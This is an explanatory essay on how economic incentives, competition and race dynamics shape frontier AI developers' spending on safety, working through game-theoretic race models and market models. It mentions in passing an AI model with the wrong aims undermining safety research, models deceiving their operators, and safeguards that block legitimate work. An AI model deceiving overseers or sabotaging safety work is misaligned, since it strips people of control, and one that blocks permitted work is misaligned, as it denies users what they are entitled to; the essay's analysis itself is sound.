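# The political economy of AI development: does long-term safety depend on economic structure?

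## What does it mean to say that AI safety depends on the economy?

Political economy is the study of how ownership, markets and political power shape each other and what gets produced. Applied to artificial intelligence (AI), it covers who pays for the most capable systems, who controls them, and what their owners stand to gain or lose from building them in different ways. Safety is part of the subject because the companies that build these systems also make most of the decisions about spending on safety, under pressure from rivals, customers, investors and governments.

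The companies in question are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China. Few firms can afford to join them. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research synthesis guided by nominees of more than 30 countries and international bodies. Running the whole business costs far more. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

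A safety measure is anything a developer does to lower the chance or size of harm: testing a model, training it to behave as intended, guarding it against theft, monitoring its use, or delaying or withholding its release. Long-term safety means keeping the risk of catastrophe, or of a lasting loss of human control, low as AI grows more capable. This is much harder than keeping a chatbot from embarrassing its developer in the short term, and outsiders have limited ways to check progress towards it. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that what the public knows about the technology and its risks has come mainly from the companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves.

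### What a safety measure costs, and whom it protects

Safety work requires money for salaries, security and outside testers. It also uses staff and computing power that the developer could have used to make its next model better. Anthropic proposed a way to track this use of staff and computing power in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that in one week, safety work used about 6% of the computing power that the company devoted to research and development. Whether that is a little or a lot depends on what the work achieved, which the percentage does not measure.

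Delaying a new model can cost more than either. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the quarter that ended on September 30, 2026, twelve times the figure a year earlier, according to a company filing reported in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). If a month's delay sent 5% of that month's revenue to a competitor, Anthropic would lose roughly $280 million in sales. Customers could leave quickly, since most pay by use and much of the revenue is not under long-term contract. The company expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, about half of it before the end of 2030, and it told investors that meeting its obligations will take "significant" revenue growth.

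A safety measure can also make the product worse to use. When OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, it warned that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it. At the same time, Anthropic was advertising 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Keeping a finished model off the market seems to be the most expensive measure. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos, which it judged too high-risk for public release, though Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, thought the stance might pay off in the long run.

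The developer pays all of these costs, but much of the protection goes to other people. Bengio and colleagues give the example of someone using a system to make sexual images of a person without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm despite never being a party to any sale. The mismatch is much larger for catastrophic harms. In the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before offering shares to the public, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It added that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. A company can pay out no more than its assets and insurance cover, so the people harmed bear any loss beyond that.

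### How a market can supply too little safety

Bengio and colleagues sort the obstacles to managing AI risk into four groups: gaps in scientific understanding, information that developers hold and outsiders lack, the difficulty of coordinating institutions, and market failure. A market failure occurs when buyers and sellers each act in their own interest and the result is worse for society than another they could have produced.

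The most common kind comes from an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction, so the decision-maker does not take it into account. Pollution is the textbook case. Bengio and colleagues stress that many AI harms fall on third parties, and that a developer has less reason to prevent a harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Courts could in principle hold the developer liable, since contract, tort and criminal law already apply to AI companies. But a claimant may struggle to show which design choice caused the harm, especially when the developer's risk management is not public, and responsibility may lie with the developer, the firm that built an application on the model, the business that deployed it or the user.

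Safety is also partly a public good, meaning people can benefit from it without paying and without leaving less for others. If one developer publishes a reliable way to detect when a model is deceiving its operators, every rival can use it for free. A lower risk of catastrophe is similar, because nobody can restrict it to paying customers. Each developer therefore has a reason to let others pay for safety. It also has a reason to doubt that its own spending will achieve much if the danger could just as easily come from a competitor's model.

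A first-mover advantage is the benefit a firm gets from being first to establish a strong position in a market. The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) explained why this advantage could be large in AI: training a model costs a great deal once, but serving each additional customer costs little. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost an estimated $40 million to train and perhaps a few cents per query to run. In such a market, the leader can take most of the customers even if its product is only slightly better. This sharpens the speed-safety trade-off, the choice between using money, staff and computing power to advance faster or to lower risk. A developer that holds a model back for more testing may lose business to a less cautious one. Governments that regard AI as a strategic asset and suspect other countries of taking less care face the same pressure.

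Anthropic's prospectus shows how closely the two sides of that choice can be linked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as stating that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. The prospectus also lists the company's growing reliance on its own models as a danger, because a model with the wrong aims could undermine the safety research it does.

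None of this proves that developers spend too little on safety. Bengio noted in January 2025 that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, so the argument relied on theory and on examples from other industries, such as early commercial airlines that cut corners on safety procedures to keep fares low. Companies also have a commercial reason to be careful, because they can lose users' trust after a harmful release, and over a long enough period that loss may outweigh what they gained by hurrying.

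### A worked example

Suppose a safety measure costs $50 million. It lowers the chance of an accident that would do $100 billion of harm by 0.1 percentage points, say from 0.3% to 0.2%. Its expected benefit is the reduction in probability multiplied by the harm:

0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million.

Society gets $100 million of protection for $50 million and should want the measure. But suppose the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost business. (A firm with $10 billion to its name could not pay more than a tenth, whatever a court ordered.) Its own expected benefit is

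0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million.

The developer would be $40 million worse off if it bought the measure, so it declines. This can happen even if everyone at the firm is careful and judges the risk correctly.

The developer would pay for the protection if a legal or economic change made it bear more than half of the harm, because its benefit would then exceed $50 million. A technical change could also lead it to pay. If engineers found a way to get the same protection for $8 million, the developer would pay even while bearing only a tenth of the harm.

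Competition can make a safety measure more expensive for a developer. Suppose the measure also delays the model, and the developer loses $60 million in profit to a rival. The measure now costs the developer $110 million, so even a developer that bore the entire $100 million harm would decline it. Most of the $60 million is not a loss to society, because the rival gains it and customers lose only the difference between the product they wanted and the one they got. Making a firm liable for the damage it does would therefore not solve the problem by itself, but a rule that imposed the same delay on both firms might remove the $60 million loss. Customer demand can also make the measure profitable. Suppose it caused no delay and made the model more reliable, bringing in $45 million of extra profit. Together with the existing $10 million benefit, that would exceed the $50 million cost, and the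 firm would adopt the measure for commercial reasons.

Put generally, with *s* for the developer's share of the harm, *p* for the reduction in probability, *H* for the harm, *R* for the extra profit that the measure brings, *C* for its direct cost and *D* for the profit lost to rivals, the developer adopts the measure when

*s* × *p* × *H* + *R* > *C* + *D*.

The least certain number here is *p*. No one can measure a change of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of an accident that has never happened, and Bengio and colleagues say that computer scientists cannot yet offer robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. If the true reduction were 0.02 points, the measure would be worth $20 million to society, and the developer would be right to refuse it. A refusal alone is therefore weak evidence of a market failure, because it may only show that the developer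 and its critics disagree about the risk.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

The claim that AI safety depends on the economy can mean several things, and evidence for the mildest version lends little support to the others.

The *incentive claim* is that economic incentives affect which safety measures developers adopt. This modest claim has a fair amount of support. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who lagged in a simulated race were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. An anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, expected market forces to push firms into releasing models even when they knew that outsized harms were probable. Perhaps the most telling evidence comes from Anthropic, which said it would expect its published measurements,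 including how it divides its computing power, to shift if developers coordinated on slowing down. That comes close to saying that its present choices depend on what its rivals do.

The incentive claim leaves open whether economic pressure makes AI safer or less safe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. Competition generally led those businesses to invest more in safety than would have maximised the industry's profit, while the supplier could invest too little because it did not receive the full value of its spending. Commercial pressure on a safeguard also does not always weaken it. Anthropic's 85% reduction in interventions on medical and biology questions may mean that dangerous requests now get through, or that a better filter has stopped interrupting doctors.

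The much stronger *dependence claim* is that developers will not achieve long-term safety unless those incentives change. Establishing it requires showing that the measures developers adopt under present conditions, for whatever reason, will fall short of what is needed. Examples of a firm declining worthwhile measures, however many, would not show this, because the measures it did adopt might still suffice, perhaps because research made them inexpensive or customers wanted reliable systems. Some developers may also give more weight to harm than their financial interests require. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that, as a public benefit corporation, the company has a legal duty to weigh stockholders' returns against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that competition does not guarantee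 collectively optimal safety but does not always reduce safety either, so its effects have to be established in the setting under study. The dependence claim could still be true, but supporting it requires evidence about how much safety is enough and what that would cost, which experiments on racing cannot supply.

The *system claim* goes further than the dependence claim. It holds that changing incentives enough requires a different kind of economy, not only better rules for the present one. Someone can accept the dependence claim but reject the system claim because they think ordinary regulation would be enough. The worked example doesn't support the system claim, since a law that raised the developer's share of the harm from 10% to 60% would have changed its decision while keeping private ownership and profit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a real proposal of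 this kind, based on the view that young companies fighting to survive will take too little care to prevent rare disasters. It would require frontier developers to carry insurance against catastrophe, so that insurers, who would have to pay, insist on minimum safeguards.

Defenders of the system claim can reasonably cite Anthropic's own warning that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity, but this shows the limits of only one remedy. For the system claim to hold, all the remedies available within a market economy would have to fail, or the companies would have to be powerful enough to stop governments from adopting them. Defenders must also account for rivalry between states, which could keep pressing developers to hurry even if there were no private shareholders.

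Unlike the other claims, the *priority claim* concerns what people should work on. It says that analysing and changing economic structure must come before technical safety work, or at least rank equally with it. Neither evidence that incentives matter nor a proof of the system claim could settle this. If nobody knows how to keep a far more capable model under human control, even a developer with perfect incentives would have no effective protection to use, which is a reason to put technical work first however badly the economy is arranged. Someone who rejects the system claim could still want economic analysis to rank equally, because a technique protects nobody until a developer has some reason to use it. The choice between technical and economic work depends on which terms of the inequality people can change, and how soon. Technical research can raise *p* or lower *C*, while changes in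 law or ownership mainly affect *s* and *D*.

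## Why would competition make a developer spend less on safety?

In the worked example, a developer turned down a safety measure because the delay would have shifted $60 million of profit to a rival. The example assumed that loss. Researchers use formal models of AI races to try to explain where it comes from, how it changes with the number of rivals and what could reduce it. In most of these models, developers face the same two pressures. A faster developer is more likely to win a large prize, and if the winner's AI causes a catastrophe, the careful losers suffer along with everyone else.

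### The race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one. Precautions cost no money in this model, and their only drawback for a team is that they lower its chance of winning.

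A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Beating an equally careful rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *ε* × *s* × *e*/*µ*. The cost is an extra chance *ε* of disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, at

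*s* = *µ*/(*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone.

Under this formula, extra teams add danger because each team is less likely to win and so gives less weight to the risk it would create by winning, while the advantage of a small lead stays the same. With *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams would take every precaution, but five would choose a safety level of 0.4, leaving a 60% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity between the five would reduce that chance to 20%, which is why Armstrong and colleagues favoured building trust between teams as well as merging them.

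Their more surprising result was that information can make the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster, again with *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks. When every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but the smaller its lead over the runner-up, the fewer precautions it can take and still stay ahead.

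Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, traced this result to the extreme assumption that the tiniest lead guarantees victory. In their model, luck also affects who wins, so cutting corners on safety gives a less certain advantage, and teams that discover a wide gap between them compete less fiercely. Across much of the range they examined, making capabilities public was safer than keeping them private. Close rivals could still push each other to cut safety, so the danger of publishing capabilities depends on how close the rivals are and how much a small lead improves the chance of winning.

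### When everyone races and everyone expects to lose

The following toy case is an illustration and doesn't come from any paper. Each of *n* firms puts a share *x* of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. A firm's chance of winning is its speed share divided by the sum of all the firms' speed shares. A winner that put *x* into speed causes a catastrophe with probability *x*. If the winner causes a catastrophe, every firm loses 1. Otherwise, the winner gains 1.

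If one firm chooses *y* while the others choose *x*, its expected payoff is

[*y*(1 − *y*) − *y*² − (*n* − 1)*x*²] / [*y* + (*n* − 1)*x*].

The first term on top comes from safe victories, the second from catastrophes the firm causes itself and the third from catastrophes its rivals cause. In a symmetric equilibrium, the firm cannot gain by moving *y* away from *x*. Setting the derivative to zero at *y* = *x* gives *n*(1 − 4*x*) = 1 − (*n* + 1)*x*, and therefore

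*x* = (*n* − 1)/(3*n* − 1).

The risk of catastrophe rises from 20% with two firms to 25% with three and 29% with five, while each firm's expected payoff falls from 0.2 to 0 and then to −0.14. With five firms, everyone would be better off if the race had never started, yet no firm wants to leave. A firm that quit would lose its chance of winning and still face a 27% risk from the other four, so its expected payoff would be −0.27.

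If all five firms agreed to hold their speed share to 5% and did so, each could expect +0.14 instead of −0.14. But a firm that secretly raised its share to 18% would expect +0.28, so the agreement would need a way to detect cheating.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found a similar turning point in a fuller model. In it, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they compete to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at or above human level. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, which raises the risk that AGI will cause a catastrophe when it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has negative expected value for the firms, but they race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University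 of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would also hit firms that had stayed out, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer when there are fewer firms than the critical number, and more dangerous when there are more. A slightly modified version of the toy case shows the same pattern. In it, a firm devoting everything to speed would take four years on average to finish, and firms discount future gains and losses by 5% a year. Quadrupling every firm's resources cuts the four years to one. The risk then falls from 22.1% to 20.8% with two firms, stays at 25% with three, and rises from 28.0% to 28.4% with five.

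These changes are small, but they have a clear cause. A firm that speeds up is more likely to end the race now, so it gives up whatever it could have expected from letting the race continue. Extra resources bring the outcome closer. If firms expect to gain from the race, this makes continuing more valuable, so they have more to lose by being rash. If they expect a loss, it makes continuing worse, so each tries harder to win.

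Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that limiting computing power could reduce safety in a market with few firms, because it leaves them fewer resources for precautions. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so they have enough resources for both speed and safety.

In their model, a firm also has a reason to commit to a slower pace, because its rivals should respond by slowing down too. In the toy case, the benefit depends heavily on the number of firms. If one of two firms commits to halving its speed share, from 20% to 10%, the other's best response is to drop to about 15%. The risk falls to 13%, and even the committing firm's expected payoff rises, from 0.20 to 0.22. If one of five firms halves its share, the other four hardly react, and the firm's payoff falls from −0.14 to −0.16, though a much smaller cut would still leave it slightly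 better off.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also thought a cautious public project could win the race safely and encourage private firms to take more care. In the toy case, however, when a public project that puts 5% into speed joins three private firms, the firms do not slow down. The project wins about one race in sixteen, and the risk falls only from 25% to 24%. A public entrant would probably need far more resources than its rivals to be careful and still have a good chance of winning.

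### Why a worse catastrophe may not deter anyone

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that rivals may not hold back even if the possible disaster is severe. Tan models two states, but the same algebra works for firms.

Suppose that deploying AGI costs $10 billion, that it has a 50% chance of being safe and that a catastrophe would cost each player $100 billion. Safe AGI is worth *V* billion dollars, all of which goes to whoever deploys first. The leader therefore expects

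0.5*V* − 50 − 10,

and the follower expects −50. Both lines contain the same expected loss from catastrophe, so it drops out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* is above 20. But the leader expects to come out ahead overall only if *V* is above 120. For any value between 20 and 120, each player would deploy at an expected loss because letting the other deploy would be worse. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

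If the catastrophe would cost each player $200 billion instead, the bottom of the region stays at 20 and the top rises to 220. As Tan notes, the region grows with the size of the catastrophe. The players still deploy at the same point, so a worse catastrophe doesn't cause more deployments, but more of them carry an expected loss.

The prospect of a worse catastrophe can make players deploy sooner if they think they are more careful than their rivals. Suppose a player puts its own chance of safe AGI at 50% and its rival's at 45%. If a catastrophe would cause $100 billion of harm, the player expects to prevent $5 billion of it by going first, and the value at which it deploys falls from 20 to 10. Tan calls this extra motive a "saviour premium" and sees it in how Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have justified their companies' part in the race. If both players think they are the more careful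 one, at least one of them is wrong, but both deploy sooner.

Tan considers two remedies. One requires the leader to deposit money that it forfeits if it deploys without independent safety certification. The deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe to each player, or $200 billion in this example, to make the leader wait until deployment benefits the two players combined. Tan accepts that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, but a smaller sum would still narrow the region. The other remedy is to share the prize. The follower would need about 45% of it in this example, which leaves little reason to go first. Tan argues that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would not be enough, because it would leave the winner's prize intact.

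This argument is weakest in its assumption that each player must either deploy now or watch its rival deploy at the same level of risk. If one player's restraint led the other to hold back too, and safety research improved in the meantime, the size of the loss from a catastrophe would matter again. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable as long as that loss would exceed the first mover's potential gain. Tan replies that their model describes players who have not yet started racing. Tan's set-up seems reasonable for a single, final deployment, but it fits less well when rivals release new AI systems every few months and can respond to one another.

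### Could developers slow down together?

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rival firms that can respond to each other. Each firm chooses how fast to develop at every moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that grows or stays the same as the gap widens. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits.

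When the danger is low, racing is the model's only equilibrium in which firms react just to the current state of the race. When the danger is high, that equilibrium disappears and firms pace themselves, with the leader pausing when it gets too far ahead of safety research. At intermediate levels of danger, both are equilibria, and firms race or hold back depending on which they expect of each other. These results differ sharply from Tan's because the model lets one firm's caution affect the other's next move.

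In a simplified version of the model with a constant risk of disaster, suppose that both firms' profits grow by 20% a year if they race and by 10% if they pace. Both are better off pacing when the risk from racing exceeds 10% a year. That threshold is high, although Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, and concern for anyone else would lower it. Firms also act on the risk they believe they face, so two firms that wrongly think it is low will race, however high it really is.

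An understanding between firms to pace development is harder to sustain when they can hide what they have built. If rivals learn of a new capability only when a firm deploys it, a firm that breaks the understanding can build a lead before anyone responds, and a longer delay makes this more tempting. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes a related problem. When the risk is high, each firm would stop if its rival did, but poor monitoring turns the race into a war of attrition in which each keeps racing in the hope that the other will stop first.

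Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour transparency, while Armstrong and colleagues found that it could add danger. The two results concern different uses of information. When firms have agreed to hold back, seeing that a rival has kept the agreement helps each of them do the same. Without an agreement, a leader that learns a rival is just behind may hurry. Tan expects verification to reduce racing while neither player is close to AGI, but to set off a sprint when one of them is. Sharing the prize could weaken the motive for that sprint.

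*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares racing with a common limit in a model of three laboratories. The laboratories pass through a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule limiting the share of computing power they may use for capability research lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to 4.1%.

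Those figures depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan adjusted the strength of competition until the laboratories chose to race at that speed. The model therefore cannot be used to predict how fast real companies would go. It is more useful for separating two reasons they might hurry: competition for the prize, and the harm that each laboratory's speed imposes on the others. Gan removed these causes in both orders and averaged the results. Competition for the prize explained 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule when the starting risk was 75%, but only 44% when it was 25%. The harm to others explained the rest. The two causes reinforce each other, since a laboratory that ignores most of the harm gives more weight to the prize. Removing only competition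 for the prize therefore closed more of the gap than these averages suggest, over 90% at the higher starting risk and 69% at the lower one.

One laboratory slowing down alone achieved much less than the common rule because its rivals slowed only partly. Gan also doubts that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, will slow the race. The accord commits the companies to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. Audits might still lower the risk at a given speed.

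Gan's most unexpected result is that open source could slow laboratories to the same pace as the common rule would. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger that its own research added to the shared frontier. Gan acknowledges that real releases are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read them too. The result also covers only the danger from developers' own progress, not from what others might do with the published findings.

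### How much the assumptions matter

Much of the risk in these models comes from assuming that the winner takes the whole prize. If the winner of a safe race in the two-firm toy case instead gets three quarters of the prize and the loser gets one quarter, the share that each firm puts into speed falls from 20% to 12.5%, and so does the risk. Several frontier developers earn money from competing models today, so a single winner taking everything is a prediction about more advanced AI, and people who doubt it should expect a weaker race. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that competition can make firms deploy too slowly, because each would like to learn from a rival's experiment before risking its own. They also found that a first-mover advantage can make firms release too early.

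The claim that each additional firm makes the race more dangerous does not hold in every model. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), players face ruin if they push an unsafe activity past an unknown threshold. Two competitors are enough to create the danger, but adding more makes the players less reckless. Polborn later co-wrote the AGI model in which more firms make things worse. Armstrong and colleagues also found that more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. In that case the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. With *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%. These models therefore give stronger support to the claim that rivalry creates danger than to the claim that a merger would reduce it.

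Most of these models also assume that only the winner can cause harm. Emery and colleagues instead let the overall risk depend partly on the loser's precautions. In their model, the race became more dangerous as the loser's safety mattered more, because losers tend to be the weaker firms, which take the fewest precautions. Firms also relied on one another's precautions instead of taking their own. Helping the leader to be careful would do little to reduce this part of the risk.

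Several of the models hold safety effort fixed, which limits what they can show about spending. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms cannot speed up safety research. In Gan's, laboratories devote a fixed 5% of their computing power to it, so competition raises the risk by leaving less time for that research to produce results. When Gan raised the share to 25% for every laboratory but still let them race, the risk fell from 75% to 53.6%. Competition could therefore make a developer less safe even if its safety spending stayed the same or rose.

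Slowing down helps only if developers learn something useful in the extra time. In Gan's main case, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by nearly two thirds. If developers learned nothing from safety research, and the danger came from using advanced systems rather than from building new ones, slowing down would only prolong the exposure. The effect of a common rule therefore depends on the quality of technical research as well as on incentives.

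The hardest assumption to defend may be that safety always slows a developer down. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that safe developers pay an extra cost and progress more slowly than those who ignore safety procedures. That fits lengthy testing before release, but models of ordinary product markets are better suited to measures that make an AI system more reliable and help to sell it. The race models apply to the precautions that remain once developers have adopted those that pay for themselves.

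### What happens when people play the race

Direct evidence from human subjects is scarce. In the main laboratory study, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and had a higher payoff in every round, whatever the opponent did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

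The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 but could then lose all their earnings in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen the unsafe option in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. The loser faced no setback and kept what they had earned during the game.

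The researchers had registered their main predictions in advance, and the data supported none of them. People did not choose the unsafe option significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Further analysis, outside those predictions, found that an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe move in the next round by more than 80%. The evidence for an effect of being ahead or behind was weaker, because the effect was only just statistically significant in one full version of the analysis and not significant in another.

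This imitation fits the idea that firms race when they expect their rivals to. But the experiment could not show that competition makes people less careful, because everyone faced the same amount of competition and nobody developed alone. It also made the winner bear the whole setback, whereas in the race models a catastrophe hurts the losers too. A better test would vary the number of players and make a disaster hurt all of them.

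Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, did vary the number of competitors, from two to five, but used language models as the players. They found no steady rise or fall in unsafe choices as groups grew. Some models could recite the rules yet lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated their expected payoffs, and rewording the game could change their choices.

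People have also acted out AI races in a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising, in which players act as company executives and government leaders. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers reported that a race usually emerged between the technology firms, which stressed safety to governments but often gave it lower priority internally. The game is not a controlled experiment, and players who expect an AI race may well create one.

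## Which safety measures does the market pay for?

Developers adopt some safety measures because customers want them. A bank has little use for a chatbot that invents account rules, and a hospital cannot risk one that leaks patient records. Measures that prevent such failures bring in extra profit (*R* in the earlier inequality), so they can be worth adopting even if an accident would cost the developer nothing.

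Reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the main training methods, pays for itself. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones they preferred. Developers use the method to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also teaches the model to follow instructions, which is much of what customers are buying. Kahn (2025) reported in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed the software company to work more closely with Anthropic because they considered its Claude models more secure.

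However, Kahn attributed Claude's success with businesses largely to its performance on tasks such as coding, so safety was probably not the main attraction. Most businesses would pay more for even a slight gain in accuracy, but Kahn thought that could change as rival models became equally good.

The type of customer matters too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Kahn that companies with consumer products tend to end up selling advertising, which gives them a reason to make those products addictive. A company that uses AI to process insurance claims doesn't want its staff to spend longer talking to the model. This argument is convenient for Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, but it does suggest that the market can reward quite different behaviour depending on who pays.

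### Paying for fewer everyday errors

Tsoy's model of an AI supply chain describes how commercial demand for safety could work. Suppose several competing travel agencies use one developer's model to answer customers' questions. The chatbot sometimes gives wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation. The companies make their decisions in four stages:

1. The developer chooses how much safety training to give the model. This training benefits every agency.
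2. The developer bargains with each agency over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency chooses how much further safety training to pay for. This training benefits only that agency.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

Each company looks ahead, so the developer chooses its training in the first stage knowing how it will affect the fees. An agency's cost of serving a customer is

*c* = *a* + *b*/*N*^*β*,

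where *N* is the amount of safety data behind its chatbot, *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* sets the size of the accident problem and *β* sets how quickly more data reduces it. If *β* is 0.5, an agency must quadruple its data to halve the cost of accidents. An agency that loses $1 million a year to accidents with 10,000 training examples would need 40,000 examples to cut the loss to $500,000, and 160,000 to cut it to $250,000. The first halving takes 30,000 new examples and the second takes 120,000. The agency stops when another example would cost more than it saves, so some accidents remain even though the agency pays for them.

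Competition gives the agencies an extra reason to invest in safety. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. Because it ignores the rivals' loss, it buys more safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. Under Tsoy's formulas, if *β* is 0.5 and the agencies' services are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), each of two agencies aims for 21% more safety data than would maximise that combined profit. With five agencies, the excess is 76%.

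More competition can still make the chatbots less safe. With more rivals, each agency sells less, so it gains less from a saving on each customer. In the same example, each of the five agencies aims for 22% less data than each of the two, which makes accidents about 14% more costly per customer. The excess may not be wasteful either, because whether there are two agencies or five, they buy less safety than would maximise the total of profits and customers' economic benefits. It would take eight or more agencies to exceed that level, and Tsoy's main measure of those benefits leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers.

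A safer model lets the developer charge agencies higher fees, but because it bargains over those fees, it receives only part of what its training is worth to them. Suppose it charges a flat subscription and captures half of the gain, and 10,000 of its general-purpose examples are only as useful as 100 of an agency's own. It will then collect only a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry.

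As long as the agencies do some training themselves, they make up for what the developer leaves out. The chatbots end up just as safe, but at a higher total cost, because each agency pays separately for work the developer could have done once for everyone. The developer's underinvestment can make the chatbots less safe only if the agencies rely entirely on its training, which can happen when there are many agencies.

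Tsoy's analysis covers only everyday errors, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. These errors happen often enough for developers to measure them and reduce them with more data, and they hurt the businesses that buy the AI model. A catastrophe might give nobody a chance to learn from it, and most of its victims would not be customers. Tsoy also assumes that extra safety training never makes an AI model less useful, so the analysis does not cover cases where a safeguard annoys paying customers.

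### Paying to wait

In Tsoy's model, safety costs money but takes no time. A working paper by Choi and colleagues at the Toulouse School of Economics models the decision to delay a release. Two firms each have an AI system that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its system now, or test it for one period and then decide whether to release it. Releasing a system reveals whether it is safe. An unsafe system does harm in the period it is released, and the firm withdraws it. A test may miss a dangerous system, but it never fails a safe one. A firm that releases a safe system first keeps more than half the market if its rival arrives later.

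Suppose a safe system earns $100 million per period if it has the market to itself, an unsafe one costs its owner $100 million, and each system has a 55% chance of being unsafe. A firm that releases alone without testing would lose an average of $10 million in the first period. If the test would catch every unsafe system, the two firms would earn the most combined if both waited.

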